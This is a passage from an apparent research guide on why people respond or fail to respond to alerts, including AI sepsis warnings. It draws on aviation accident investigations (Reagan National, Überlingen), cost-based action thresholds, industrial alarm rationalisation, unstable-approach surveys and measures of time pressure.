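| 15 s | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks to keep clear by eye. The controller approves. |
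| 5 s | Another airliner calls the tower. The controller is talking to it when the aircraft collide. |
| 1 s | The airliner's pilots react to the helicopter and pull up. |

One controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and the helicopters, jobs normally split between two people at that hour under the tower's procedures. Ninety seconds before the collision, he had twelve aircraft on frequency, five of them helicopters. During the last two minutes, he was speaking or listening on the radio for 72 seconds. He had moved the airliner to runway 33 to make room for departures from runway 1, and he had to get one of those departures out of the way before the airliner landed. The NTSB found that enough staff were on duty to split the job and that the supervisor should have done so.

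The controller spoke to the helicopter about six seconds after the alert began, but he remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan. The recordings do not show whether he noticed it before the alert, so they cannot establish that he was responding to it. His response is also hard to classify as "followed" or "not followed". Once he recognised that the aircraft were dangerously close, federal rules required him to issue a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a manoeuvre to make immediately. He instead asked a question, then gave an instruction that the helicopter crew did not hear, and he never warned the airliner. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision.

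It also offered an explanation for why the controller asked whether the helicopter crew still had the airliner in sight instead of issuing a safety alert. He was short of time, and asking took less thought than composing an alert. He also expected the helicopter to keep clear, because its instructor had said he would. The conflict alert did little to change that expectation, since it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was.

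In the airliner, the important fact is that TCAS never issued a resolution advisory. On descent, the system blocks all of them below 900 feet above the ground, so at 450 feet it could only alert the pilots to look for traffic. Below 400 feet, the spoken alert would also have been disabled, leaving only a yellow word on the display. The limits exist to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had adjusted the limits.

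The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the traffic advisory, but this is poor evidence that the pilots ignored it, because their airline prescribed no spoken reply. The airline's manual told crews to try to see the traffic and not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The captain was lining up with the runway by hand, while the first officer monitored the approach and another aircraft taking off across their path. If the first officer had glanced at his display, he would have seen a symbol one mile ahead and 200 feet below. But for the next nine seconds, the helicopter's lights were probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind them. The NTSB concluded that workload, the helicopter's poor visibility and its lack of apparent movement kept the crew from seeing it in time. Continuing the approach may therefore have been an appropriate response to the advisory, even though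 it ended in a collision.

The crew may also have taken the absence of an order to climb as a sign that the conflict was minor, though the record cannot confirm this. Many of the airline's pilots whom the NTSB interviewed did not know the height below which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories. If the crew didn't know it either, this would be reliance in the narrow sense, because they would have been trusting the lack of an advisory when the system's designers had turned advisories off at that height. The crew could also hear the controller telling the helicopter to pass behind a jet of their type, which may have reassured them too.

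The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. The crew carried tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, well before either of the other systems. But pilots in their unit did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio. There is no sign that a warning reached the crew, so it would be a mistake to count this as a warning they disregarded.

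The NTSB used simulation for a counterpart to the fourth sweep, rather than asking pilots what they would have done. It simulated the encounter with a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, altered so that it could issue resolution advisories (instructions to manoeuvre) at lower heights. The altered system issued an advisory to the airliner's crew and cut the risk of collision by more than 90 per cent. That figure applies to the geometry of one accident and does not account for unnecessary advisories that the same change might produce on other approaches. Because of that possibility, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to evaluate lower limits before requiring them.

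The responses to the alerts were also only the last part of what led to the accident. The first cause the NTSB listed was the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to the approach to runway 33.

### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev airliner above Überlingen, in southern Germany, received two contradictory instructions, whereas the airliner's crew at Reagan National had received too little instruction. The Tupolev and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height. According to the 2004 report by the BFU, the German accident investigators, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. Both aircraft descended, and 71 people died in the collision.

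The cockpit recording preserves some of the crew's reasoning. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and the instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The recording is better evidence than a later interview would be, because the men spoke before they knew the outcome. They had plainly heard and understood the resolution advisory but had to decide whether it or the controller's instruction took priority, so making the advisory louder or clearer would have been the wrong remedy.

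The BFU named the crew's continued descent among the immediate causes, but it also found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as a main defence against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. A careful crew following that guidance could make the mistake of obeying the controller. The controller was working two positions alone, and maintenance work had disabled the visual version of his conflict alert.

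A researcher studying an AI recommendation should therefore ask what other instructions the user had at the time. A nurse who does not act on a sepsis warning may have a doctor's order to wait. In the third sweep, the researcher can usefully ask, "Which of the two did you think you had to follow?" and "What would have happened to you if you had followed the other one?"

### Hindsight, memory and missing counts

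People judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases that came in two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

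Accident reports are prone to the same effect. The assistant controller at Reagan National said she had been writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft, which was her main duty, and left the notes until later. That may well be right, but taking notes was a routine part of her job, and on most nights nobody would have questioned it. One safeguard is to mix the episode with others that ended uneventfully and show reviewers each one only up to the moment of decision.

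The timing of those notes is also uncertain. The NTSB writes in one part of its report that she heard the instruction to pass behind the airliner and then turned to her notes, and in another that she was already writing when she heard the conflict alert. In the second version, the notes could have kept her from spotting the conflict before the alert, while in the first she turned to them afterwards. A second sweep is meant to catch this kind of discrepancy while the witness is still present.

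People also fill gaps in their memory with what usually happens. The supervisor recalled that in the hour before the accident the tower was working only "one helicopter at a time". The NTSB's counts for the last 20 minutes show the controller working between three and five. The supervisor did not remember the conflict alert either. The NTSB thought that more than two hours at his post had probably made him less alert. That is plausible, but an interviewer cannot tell afterwards whether he never noticed the helicopters or noticed them and later remembered an ordinary evening.

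The local controller's memory was partly accurate. He said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, and the records show a peak of ten aircraft at about that time. But he thought his workload was easing by the end, when his radio transmissions had risen from about 4.5 to 7.7 a minute. Researchers can reasonably use interviews to learn what people felt and wanted, and recordings to establish the number, frequency and order of events.

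Studying a single accident, however carefully, cannot show a researcher the occasions when people treated the same output in the same way and were right. The tower's system produced five separate conflict alerts in the last 18 minutes before the collision, and controllers said that many such alerts concerned aircraft that were not in conflict. To judge how controllers respond to these alerts, a researcher would need to know what they did about every alert over many evenings. Likewise, a researcher would need recorded data from many flights to learn how often pilots disobey a resolution advisory, because the Tupolev crew's decision is only one case.

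The same gap affects judgements about habits. The FAA's flight-tracking data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 4,067 encounters in which an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of the two routes came within 1,000 feet of each other. Letting helicopter pilots keep clear by eye had nearly always worked, so the controller had good reason to expect it to work again. The NTSB nevertheless considered the risk unacceptable. The two judgements are consistent, because an expectation that is reasonable for a controller can still be a bad basis for designing the airspace.

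Organizations that use AI systems also need to store each output as displayed, so that interviewers can compare it with the user's memory. Investigators could work out what TCAS would have displayed because its rules and limits are fixed, but a hospital that has retrained its sepsis model since an incident may be unable to reproduce the score or explanation that the nurse saw.

### When a general interview is enough

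The NTSB also asked people not involved in the accident about their usual practice. One Army instructor said he sometimes answered a controller's traffic advisory before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. The instructor in the accident helicopter had replied almost at once, when the airliner was so far away that it was one of several points of light. The NTSB inferred from the speed of his reply and the habits of other pilots that he had answered by rote and had probably identified the wrong aircraft. His colleague's account made this inference more credible but could not prove what he did that night.

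General interviews are enough to find out what people know, believe or have been told. A dozen conversations would establish that some pilots don't know about the 900-foot limit, or that nurses think a sepsis alert goes off for anyone who has just walked down the corridor. These interviews are also quick, and a team that knows nothing about a ward can use them to list possible reasons for inaction before choosing which incidents to study.

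General recollections are not enough to explain why somebody did or did not act. The clinician who recalled often dismissing sepsis alerts to clear the screen was summarising many episodes, and may have remembered the most annoying ones. An interviewer using the critical decision method would ask which patient the last dismissed alert concerned, what he was typing when it appeared, and whether he went back to it. The interviewer might learn that he had examined that patient ten minutes earlier.

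People can also be wrong about what they would do. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues found that airline pilots in a simulator did what they had said they would not do. An interview about a real incident at least starts from something the person did, which a log can often confirm. But it doesn't show how common the person's reason for acting is. If three of eight operators mention the sticking valve, the researcher knows to include the standby pump in the study, and she can check the maintenance records to see how many of the winter's warnings arrived while that valve was out of order.

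## Working out what acting, checking and ignoring cost

The operator who feared that the standby pump's valve would stick was weighing a needless switch against a failed bearing. A researcher can calculate the same trade-off to see whether leaving the pump running made sense for the operator. The method comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer proposed it in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a sore throat if a streptococcal infection seems likely enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the harm.

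### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true. *B* is what a person gains by acting on a true alarm rather than ignoring it, and *C* is what she loses by acting on a false one rather than ignoring it. Ignoring the alarm therefore counts as zero. Acting brings *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

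Adding *pC* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the action threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

*The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's own version, which starts from four outcomes: a sick or healthy patient, treated or untreated. *B* is the difference treatment makes to a sick patient, and *C* is the harm it does to a healthy one.

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so a researcher can measure both in money, minutes or arbitrary points. The ratio is the largest number of false alarms a person will accept for each true one, so someone for whom *B* is four times *C* will accept up to four.

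### How often the alarm is true

To use the threshold, the researcher needs a value for *p*. The usual starting point is the alarm's PPV, which depends on the *base rate* (the share of patients who have the condition), *sensitivity* (the share of those patients whom the system flags) and *specificity* (the share of the other patients whom it does not flag).

Suppose a hospital has a sepsis alarm with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and the base rate is 2 per cent. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis and the alarm flags 16 of them. The other 980 do not have sepsis, but the alarm flags 98 of them too. That makes 114 alarms, of which 16 are true, so the PPV is about 14 per cent. In general,

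PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The system classifies about 90 per cent of patients correctly, yet six of every seven alarms are false.

These invented figures are close to real ones. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a machine-learning system sold with a common American patient-record program. The model was running in *silent mode*, scoring live patients without showing clinicians the scores. Over 31,951 hospital stays, the base rate was 3.3 per cent, the sensitivity 62 per cent, the specificity 87.6 per cent and the PPV 14.5 per cent.

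That PPV counts each stay once. Tuttle and colleagues also assessed the score hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By that measure the PPV averaged 4 per cent, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The hourly figure is probably closer to what a nurse would experience if the system kept warning her about the same patient. The per-stay figure is closer if the system warns only once per stay, so the researcher has to know how the hospital has set up its alarms before choosing between them.

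PPV also varies widely between hospitals and systems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites values from 5.8 to 54 per cent for sepsis alerts in emergency departments. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. It found that the newer Epic model had a low PPV and that its performance varied greatly between institutions.

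Even within one hospital, it is risky to estimate a ward's PPV from its base rate alone. A ward with a base rate of 5 per cent would have a PPV of about 30 per cent instead of 14 if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, but they may not. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet the PPV was lower in the older group (13.7 against 22.9 per cent) because the model flagged so many older patients who did not have sepsis.

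### The hospital's threshold and the nurse's

Suppose that the hospital gains 100 points when a nurse acts on a true alarm and loses 5 when a nurse acts on a false one. Its threshold is 5/105, or about 5 per cent. The alarm's PPV of 14 per cent is above that, so the hospital wants nurses to act on it.

The nurse on duty also loses 5 points when she acts on a false alarm, because she has to call a doctor, take blood and put off her other patients. But she gains only 20 from acting on a true one. The hospital's 100 includes benefits that don't reach her, such as a shorter stay and an avoided lawsuit, so the difference doesn't mean that she cares a fifth as much about the patient. Her threshold is 5/25, or 20 per cent. She would accept four false alarms for every true one and is getting about six, so she has reason not to act.

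The same gap affects how a hospital sets an alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, point out that the best balance between false alarms and misses depends on both what each error costs and how common the event is. A designer who uses the hospital's costs will choose a setting that produces more false alarms than the nurse has reason to tolerate. But at the 4 per cent that Tuttle and colleagues found hour by hour, even the hospital in this example would be worse off if nurses acted on every alarm.

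### Adding the cost of checking

The nurse can also look at the patient before she decides. Suppose that this check always gives the right answer, and that she loses *k* by making it, whether the alarm is true or false. If the alarm is true, she then acts and gains *B*. If it is false, she does nothing more. Checking is therefore worth *pB* − *k* on average.

Checking is better than ignoring when *p* is above *k*/*B*. It is better than acting at once when *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, the expected cost of acting needlessly, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *k*/*C*. For the nurse, a check that costs 1 point is the best choice when *p* is between 5 per cent (1/20) and 80 per cent (1 − 1/5), so she checks at 14 per cent. If the check costs 4 points, both limits are 20 per cent, so checking is never better than both alternatives. At 14 per cent, she does best to ignore the alarm.

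The following table gives the average value of each response, in points per alarm, when the PPV is 14 per cent, assuming that a check takes as many points from the hospital as from the nurse.

| Response | Nurse, *k* = 1 | Nurse, *k* = 4 | Hospital, *k* = 1 | Hospital, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −1.5 | −1.5 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Check first | 1.8 | −1.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

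The alarm is equally accurate in all four columns. A check might cost the nurse 1 point when the patient is in the next bay and 4 when he is at the far end of another ward. She has reason to stop checking once a check costs more than about 2.8 points, but the hospital still loses about 10 points whenever she ignores an alarm.

In a laboratory, people seem to check less when checking takes them away from something else. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students steer a marker with a joystick while an automated aid warned of people in surveillance photographs. The students earned points for both tasks but could see only one at a time, so they lost steering points when they looked at the photographs. The aid's alarms were right 70 per cent of the time. Over 100 short trials, the share of alarms that students followed without looking rose from 29 to 54 per cent.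 Their steering scores went up and their detection scores hardly changed, though practice may explain part of the steering gain. By the end, about 15 students almost always followed alarms without looking, and about as many almost never did. Schuler and Yang say the second group discarded the aid, but their measure doesn't distinguish students who ignored an alarm from students who checked it first.

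### What the model leaves out

PPV is an average over all alarms, but the nurse is dealing with one patient. Suppose she has just seen him sitting up and eating lunch, and that this is half as common among flagged patients who have sepsis as among those who don't. The odds that the alarm is true fall from 16:98 to 8:98, and the probability falls from 14 to 7.5 per cent. Someone who knew only the PPV would overestimate her reason to act.

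Users may misread an AI system's score as a probability. The Epic model's score, for example, runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability. A nurse whose threshold for acting is a 20 per cent chance of sepsis might think she should act on a score of 25, although only 14.5 per cent of the hospital stays flagged at 25 or above involved sepsis.

Real checks can also be wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer accounted for this by including the test's accuracy in the calculation. If the nurse's check confirms only 90 per cent of true alarms and rules out only 90 per cent of false ones, its value to her at *k* = 1 falls from 1.8 points to 1.1. Checking is still her best choice, but she would now stop checking if *k* rose above about 2.1 points, instead of 2.8.

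The model treats *B* and *C* as fixed, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold changes with the patient's condition, since withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. The same alarm may be both more likely to be true and more important to act on in a sicker patient. *B* can also shrink during a slow check. Besides acting, checking or ignoring, people can wait an hour, or give a little fluid and watch, as clinicians did on the rounds that Sivaraman and colleagues joined. If the output is a paragraph from a language model, each claim in it may have its own *p*, *B* and *C*.

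Nobody on a ward works out these sums. Researchers can use them to test whether a person's presumed reasons would justify a decision, but they still need observation or interviews to learn whether those were the person's actual reasons.

### Finding real values

Time is the easiest cost to measure. An observer can note when an operator leaves for pump 3 with the vibration meter and when he returns to the desk, or time a nurse's walk to a bedside in the same way. But if she times only the checks people make, she will probably underestimate *k*, because people check when it is easy. She can estimate the cost of the other checks by walking the route herself at the times when nobody went. The cost of a check also depends on when it happens. Ten minutes away from the desk may matter almost not at all during a quiet hour, but could ruin a batch during a start-up.

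A check may also take a colleague's time. Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues, in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed nine intensive care clinicians and nurses in London and found that they often wanted a colleague's confirmation when they were unsure. Timing only the nurse would leave out the time of a doctor who left another patient to give a second opinion. Hospitals may not notice this work. Xie and colleagues count verification among the burdens that digital systems can place on nurses, and want managers to measure the different kinds of burden separately.

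Much of the researcher's remaining work is to identify who bears each consequence of acting or not acting, and to look for evidence of it other than that person's word. For the warning about pump 3, the list of consequences might begin like this.

| Consequence | Who bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product lost during a switch | The company, and the operator if her bonus depends on output | Production records, pay rules |
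| Opening the valves | The field operator | Timed observation |
| Questions about a needless switch | The operator who signed the log | Earlier log entries and what followed them |
| A mechanic called out for nothing | The mechanic, and the operator who has to work with him afterwards | Call-out sheets, interviews with both |
| Bearing failure after an ignored warning | The company, anyone near the pump, and the operator if managers blame her | Incident reports, disciplinary records |
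| Legal liability | The company, and sometimes the individual | Contracts, past claims, a lawyer's advice |

Blame can make operators either more or less willing to act on a warning. If managers question needless switches, they raise the operator's *C*. If they review every ignored warning that came true, they raise her *B*, because acting now also protects her from blame. Disciplinary records can mislead here, because they may show that nobody has been in trouble for a needless switch in ten years while every operator believes that somebody was. The belief matters more for predicting what operators will do, though knowing that it is wrong helps in deciding what the plant should fix.

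Researchers can also ask people for the trade-off directly. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried this with postgraduate students who had worked in health care. Each group listed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, and reworded them to remove overlap. After rating and discussing the harms, each student divided 100 points among them. The threshold is the share given to the harms of acting wrongly. This is the same formula as before, because the harm of failing to act is the loss of the benefit that acting would have brought. The nurse in the example would give 20 points to the harms of acting on a false alarm and 80 to the harms of ignoring a true one.

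The answers depended on how the researchers asked. Dividing points gave a threshold of about 50 per cent for treating a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis. When Jacobs and colleagues instead showed students descriptions of patients and asked whom they would treat, the threshold was 36 per cent. Groups also differed. One set the threshold for changing a patient's HIV treatment at 24 per cent and another at 46. The first group had listed four harms of wrongly changing treatment and seven of wrongly not changing it, while the second had listed seven and six. This suggests that people may give more points to whichever side has more harms listed, although the study did not test that.

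Researchers can infer a threshold from behaviour, as with the descriptions of patients, by presenting cases with different probabilities and finding the probability at which people act half the time. In live use, they could compare how staff respond on wards where the PPV differs. But the same behaviour can have several explanations. If a nurse ignores an alarm with a PPV of 14 per cent, her threshold may be 20 per cent because checking takes a lot of time and effort. She may instead have the hospital's threshold of 5 per cent but believe that only 3 per cent of alarms are true, or she may not have seen the alarm.

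*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2022) analyses a general version of this problem, in which a person can learn more, at a cost, before choosing. It proves that knowing the cost of learning puts no testable limit on what she will choose unless one also knows something about what each choice is worth to her. So a timed measurement of *k* can't explain a refusal without some independent evidence about *B* and *C*. A researcher who infers a high threshold from a nurse's refusals and then uses it to explain them would be arguing in a circle.

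Every method has its faults, so working with ranges is safer. In the example, with *B* at 20 and the PPV at 14 per cent, ignoring is the nurse's best choice if *C* is above about 3.3 and *k* above about 2.8. A researcher who can show that both are well above those figures does not need their exact values.

### Alarm rationalisation in industry

Process plants already write down part of this information during *alarm rationalisation*, a review in which a team goes through a plant's alarms one at a time, decides whether each is needed and records why. Three documents guide the practice: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, which is based on ISA-18.2, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. ISA-18.2, as quoted in Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*, defines an alarm as a signal of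 an abnormal condition "requiring a response", so a message that gives the operator nothing to do shouldn't be an alarm.

In Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, the team first checks that the alarm is valid and works out the consequence of inaction. It then documents the likely cause, how the operator can confirm it, what she should do and how long she has. From this it assigns a priority and sets the limit at which the alarm sounds. An invented entry for the bearing warning might record that inaction would wreck the pump and lose six hours' production, and that the operator has two hours to confirm the fault with a vibration reading and switch to the standby pump.

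A researcher can get most of the company's *B* from the consequence of inaction in such an entry, and the confirmation step identifies the check whose cost she has to measure. But the documented basis that exida, a safety consultancy, describes covers cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond. It leaves out how often the alarm is false and what a needless response costs the operator. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* reports that the chemical company Solvay set its priorities by scoring risks to people, the environment, assets, quality and productivity, none of which covers an awkward conversation with a mechanic.

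Records can also overstate consequences. Hills's student thesis, which compared one company's alarms with the standards, found that staff had given alarms high priority five to six times as often as the standard limit allows. If too many alarms are marked high priority, the researcher cannot use the recorded priority to estimate *B*. Plants can also assume too much of the operator. Some count an alarm as a layer of protection in their safety calculations, and Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* warns that they may then use an unrealistic figure for the chance that the operator fails to respond.

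Emerson's *Make some alarming moves* (2009) illustrates what can happen in a control room where alarms are poorly managed. The horn sounds eight times in 20 minutes, and the operator acknowledges all eight alarms but acts on two. These are a vendor's typical figures, not results from a study. By ISA's definition, either the other six were not really alarms or the operator failed to respond to six abnormal conditions. A rationalisation team would have to review all six to find out which.

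### Why crews continue unstable approaches

Airline crews are a clear example of people not doing what a rule requires. An approach is *unstable* if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, descending too quickly or not ready to land. Most airlines then require the crew to *go around*, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. Crews do this in about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation (Blajev and Curtis, 2017). They are responding to a criterion rather than an AI output, but they face the same kind of choice as the nurse, because most unstable approaches end in a normal landing.

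Going around has its own risks, including a higher chance of losing control of the aircraft. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore argue that crews should go around only when continuing the approach is riskier than going around, which is an action threshold expressed in words.

They also cite an estimate that going around could have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions, accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway. A crew would need to know how likely an unstable approach is to end in an excursion, which this estimate does not show. Just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, so the criterion misses many of the accidents it is meant to prevent. But only about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and they account for nearly half of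 the landing excursions. By a rough calculation, an unstable approach is therefore about twenty times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion.

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent approach to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. Pilots who had experienced both a go-around and a continued unstable approach were randomly assigned to describe one or the other, so differences in how cautious the pilots were are unlikely to explain the results for these two groups.

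| Pilots' answers | Went around | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of reluctance to deal with a go-around (1 to 4) | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Company reprimands pilots for continuing | 50% | 45% |
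| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

Pilots who continued reported more pressure to land, but neither group rated it high. Few thought that their company punished go-arounds, and only about half thought that it punished continuing. The groups differed by far the most in how risky they thought the approach was. In the terms of the model, crews seem to have continued mainly because they thought *p* was low, and only partly because of the cost of going around. But pilots who landed safely may well remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. Wind shear, poor visibility and wet or icy runways were also more common in the approaches that ended in a go-around.

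That last difference suggests that pilots apply their own threshold, which depends on the conditions. In a second part of the survey, pilots said when they would go around in an imaginary approach. Poor braking conditions made them much less tolerant. Overall, they wanted to be on the right path by about 800 feet but thought they could still correct their speed and rate of descent at about 500. A rule that sets one height for everything will therefore seem too strict to them on a long, dry runway. Blajev and Curtis propose letting crews adjust some limits in advance, under company guidance.

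Managers were poorly placed to change the costs because they didn't know how rarely crews complied. The 34 who estimated the rate across the industry gave an average of 20 per cent, about seven times the real figure. Only 128 managers qualified for the survey, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most.

### When a refusal is an error

Suppose an audit finds that the nurse ignored 50 sepsis alarms, seven of which were true. If each check would have lost her 4 points, ignoring the alarm was her best choice all 50 times, even though an auditor would naturally record at least seven errors. On average, ignoring an alarm was also bad for the hospital. More training in what the alarm means would not change either fact, because she already understands it.

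This makes her refusals understandable, but they may still be inappropriate. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the rational decision as the one with the highest expected utility, and gives the patient's years of healthy life as an example of utility. By that standard, the nurse's tiredness and the doctor's irritation matter only as far as they affect patients. An auditor therefore has to state whose costs she is counting. She may find that the nurse acted sensibly given the nurse's own costs, but that the hospital gave her a job in which doing so harms patients.

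Pilots who had continued an unstable approach tended to agree afterwards that they should not have done so, although most described a normal landing. Yet they also thought their company's criteria were unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis suspect that this is partly rationalisation. A pilot could also sincerely believe that the rule is too strict in general and that they should not have continued that particular approach.

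Costs cannot explain every ignored alarm. If a check costs the nurse 1 point and she still ignores the alarm, she has made the worse choice by her own valuation. She may have missed the alarm, forgotten it or underestimated how often it was true. Or she may be biased, meaning that she regularly departs from what her own costs and information would justify.

Calling a user biased adds something only if it predicts choices that costs and beliefs do not. One test is to tell some nurses that one alarm in seven is true and others that six in seven are false. The information is identical, so if the second group acts less often, costs can't explain the difference. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* offers a more formal account, in which a clinician's threshold for treating combines calculation and gut feeling. If her gut feeling is that treatment does more harm than good, she will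 want more certainty before she treats than the calculation alone requires. But the weight on gut feeling is adjustable, and a researcher who set it after seeing the decisions not to treat could make the model fit nearly any of those decisions. The researcher would have to estimate the weight from other decisions first.

In the plant, the managers could run a simpler experiment by moving the vibration meter from its locked cupboard to a hook beside the control-room door for a month. If operators begin to take readings after most warnings, the time and effort of checking were a large part of why they had not done so before. If they take no more readings than before, the researcher has either underestimated how much time and effort the rest of the check takes or needs to look for another reason.

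## Measuring time pressure

People use "time pressure" to mean three things that don't always go together. The *time available* runs from the arrival of an output to the last moment at which a response could still change the outcome. The *time required* is how long the user needs to notice the output, check it and act. *Felt pressure* is how rushed the user feels. Hanging the vibration meter by the control-room door would save an operator a few minutes on every check, but whether those minutes matter depends on the time available. An operator may feel calm because a warning gives her two hours, although the only colleague who can open the valves will be busy for most of them. Another may feel rushed by a ringing phone when nothing at the plant requires action before morning.

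### How long the user has

The time available to act on an alert runs out before the accident happens. At Reagan National, the conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, but the controller had less than 26 seconds to act because the pilots needed time to hear an instruction and move the aircraft. Event records show when the alert and the accident occurred, but a researcher usually needs a model of the physical process to find the last moment when acting could have helped.

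Nuclear engineers simulate a fault and have the simulated operators respond after increasingly long delays, until the response no longer prevents the damage. The longest delay that still works is the time window. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report gives windows for preventing damage to a reactor's core, calculated with the program RELAP5. One case was a coolant leak in which operators have to start a backup water supply by hand. The report used best estimates, whereas older assessments had used deliberately cautious assumptions. A cautious window is useful for proving that a plant is safe, but a researcher who used one to explain past behaviour might conclude that operators had run out of time when they hadn't.

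The chemical plant has no such model of its pump bearings, but it has maintenance records. If one bearing failed 45 minutes after a warning and another failed nearly two hours after, the researcher has a range, and the operators could not know where in that range the next failure would fall. Sepsis has no single deadline either, because harm generally grows with delay. A researcher studying sepsis has to choose a delay she considers too long and explain why.

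### How long a response takes

The simplest way to measure time required is a timed walk-through. Suppose that on a quiet afternoon, with the field operator standing by, staff take 3 minutes to read and discuss the pump warning, 10 to take a vibration reading and 15 to open the valves and switch pumps. If the bearing fails after 45 minutes, the 28 minutes they need leave 17 to spare.

The night shift in the observation record was slower. The field operator was busy with a tanker and did not take the reading until 56 minutes after the warning. If he had found a fault and needed another 15 minutes to switch pumps, he would have finished 71 minutes after the warning, 26 minutes too late for that bearing. Nearly all the extra time was spent waiting for him, and the walk-through did not include that wait.

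Nuclear regulators allow for this problem. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables to duplicate sets of safety equipment, the NRC required plants to separate such cables or protect them with barriers. Some plants instead relied on staff to go out and operate equipment by hand during a fire. In 2007 the NRC published criteria for judging whether they could do it in time. An action is *feasible* if staff can complete it within the time available. The plant shows this with a timed demonstration. The action is *reliable* only if different crews could repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions.

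To show reliability, the plant has to allow for delays that the demonstration could not reproduce. These might come from smoke, noise, faulty radios, a fire in a different place, or a crew member who is less strong or is slowed by stress. The plant also has to allow enough time to recover from an initial mistake. In effect, it compares a slow response with a fast-developing fire, rather than two averages.

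If the margin is too small, the plant may have to automate the action. A standard now titled *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* has long covered this decision. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, an earlier edition gave criteria for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or an automatic system had to.

The fire criteria cover actions that staff take under a written procedure. Someone who receives an AI warning also has to decide whether to believe it, so the time required must include any check. Nuclear analysts measure this part by running crews through simulated faults and plotting the share that have not yet worked out what is wrong against the time since the first sign. A similar curve for AI outputs would show how many users had decided after one, five and ten minutes. An average would hide the slowest users, who are the most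 likely to run out of time.

### How rushed people feel

Researchers usually measure felt pressure with a questionnaire. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, participants also compare these six items in pairs, and the researcher gives more weight to the items participants consider more important. A study of time pressure should report the time-demand rating separately, because a frustrating task can also raise the overall score.

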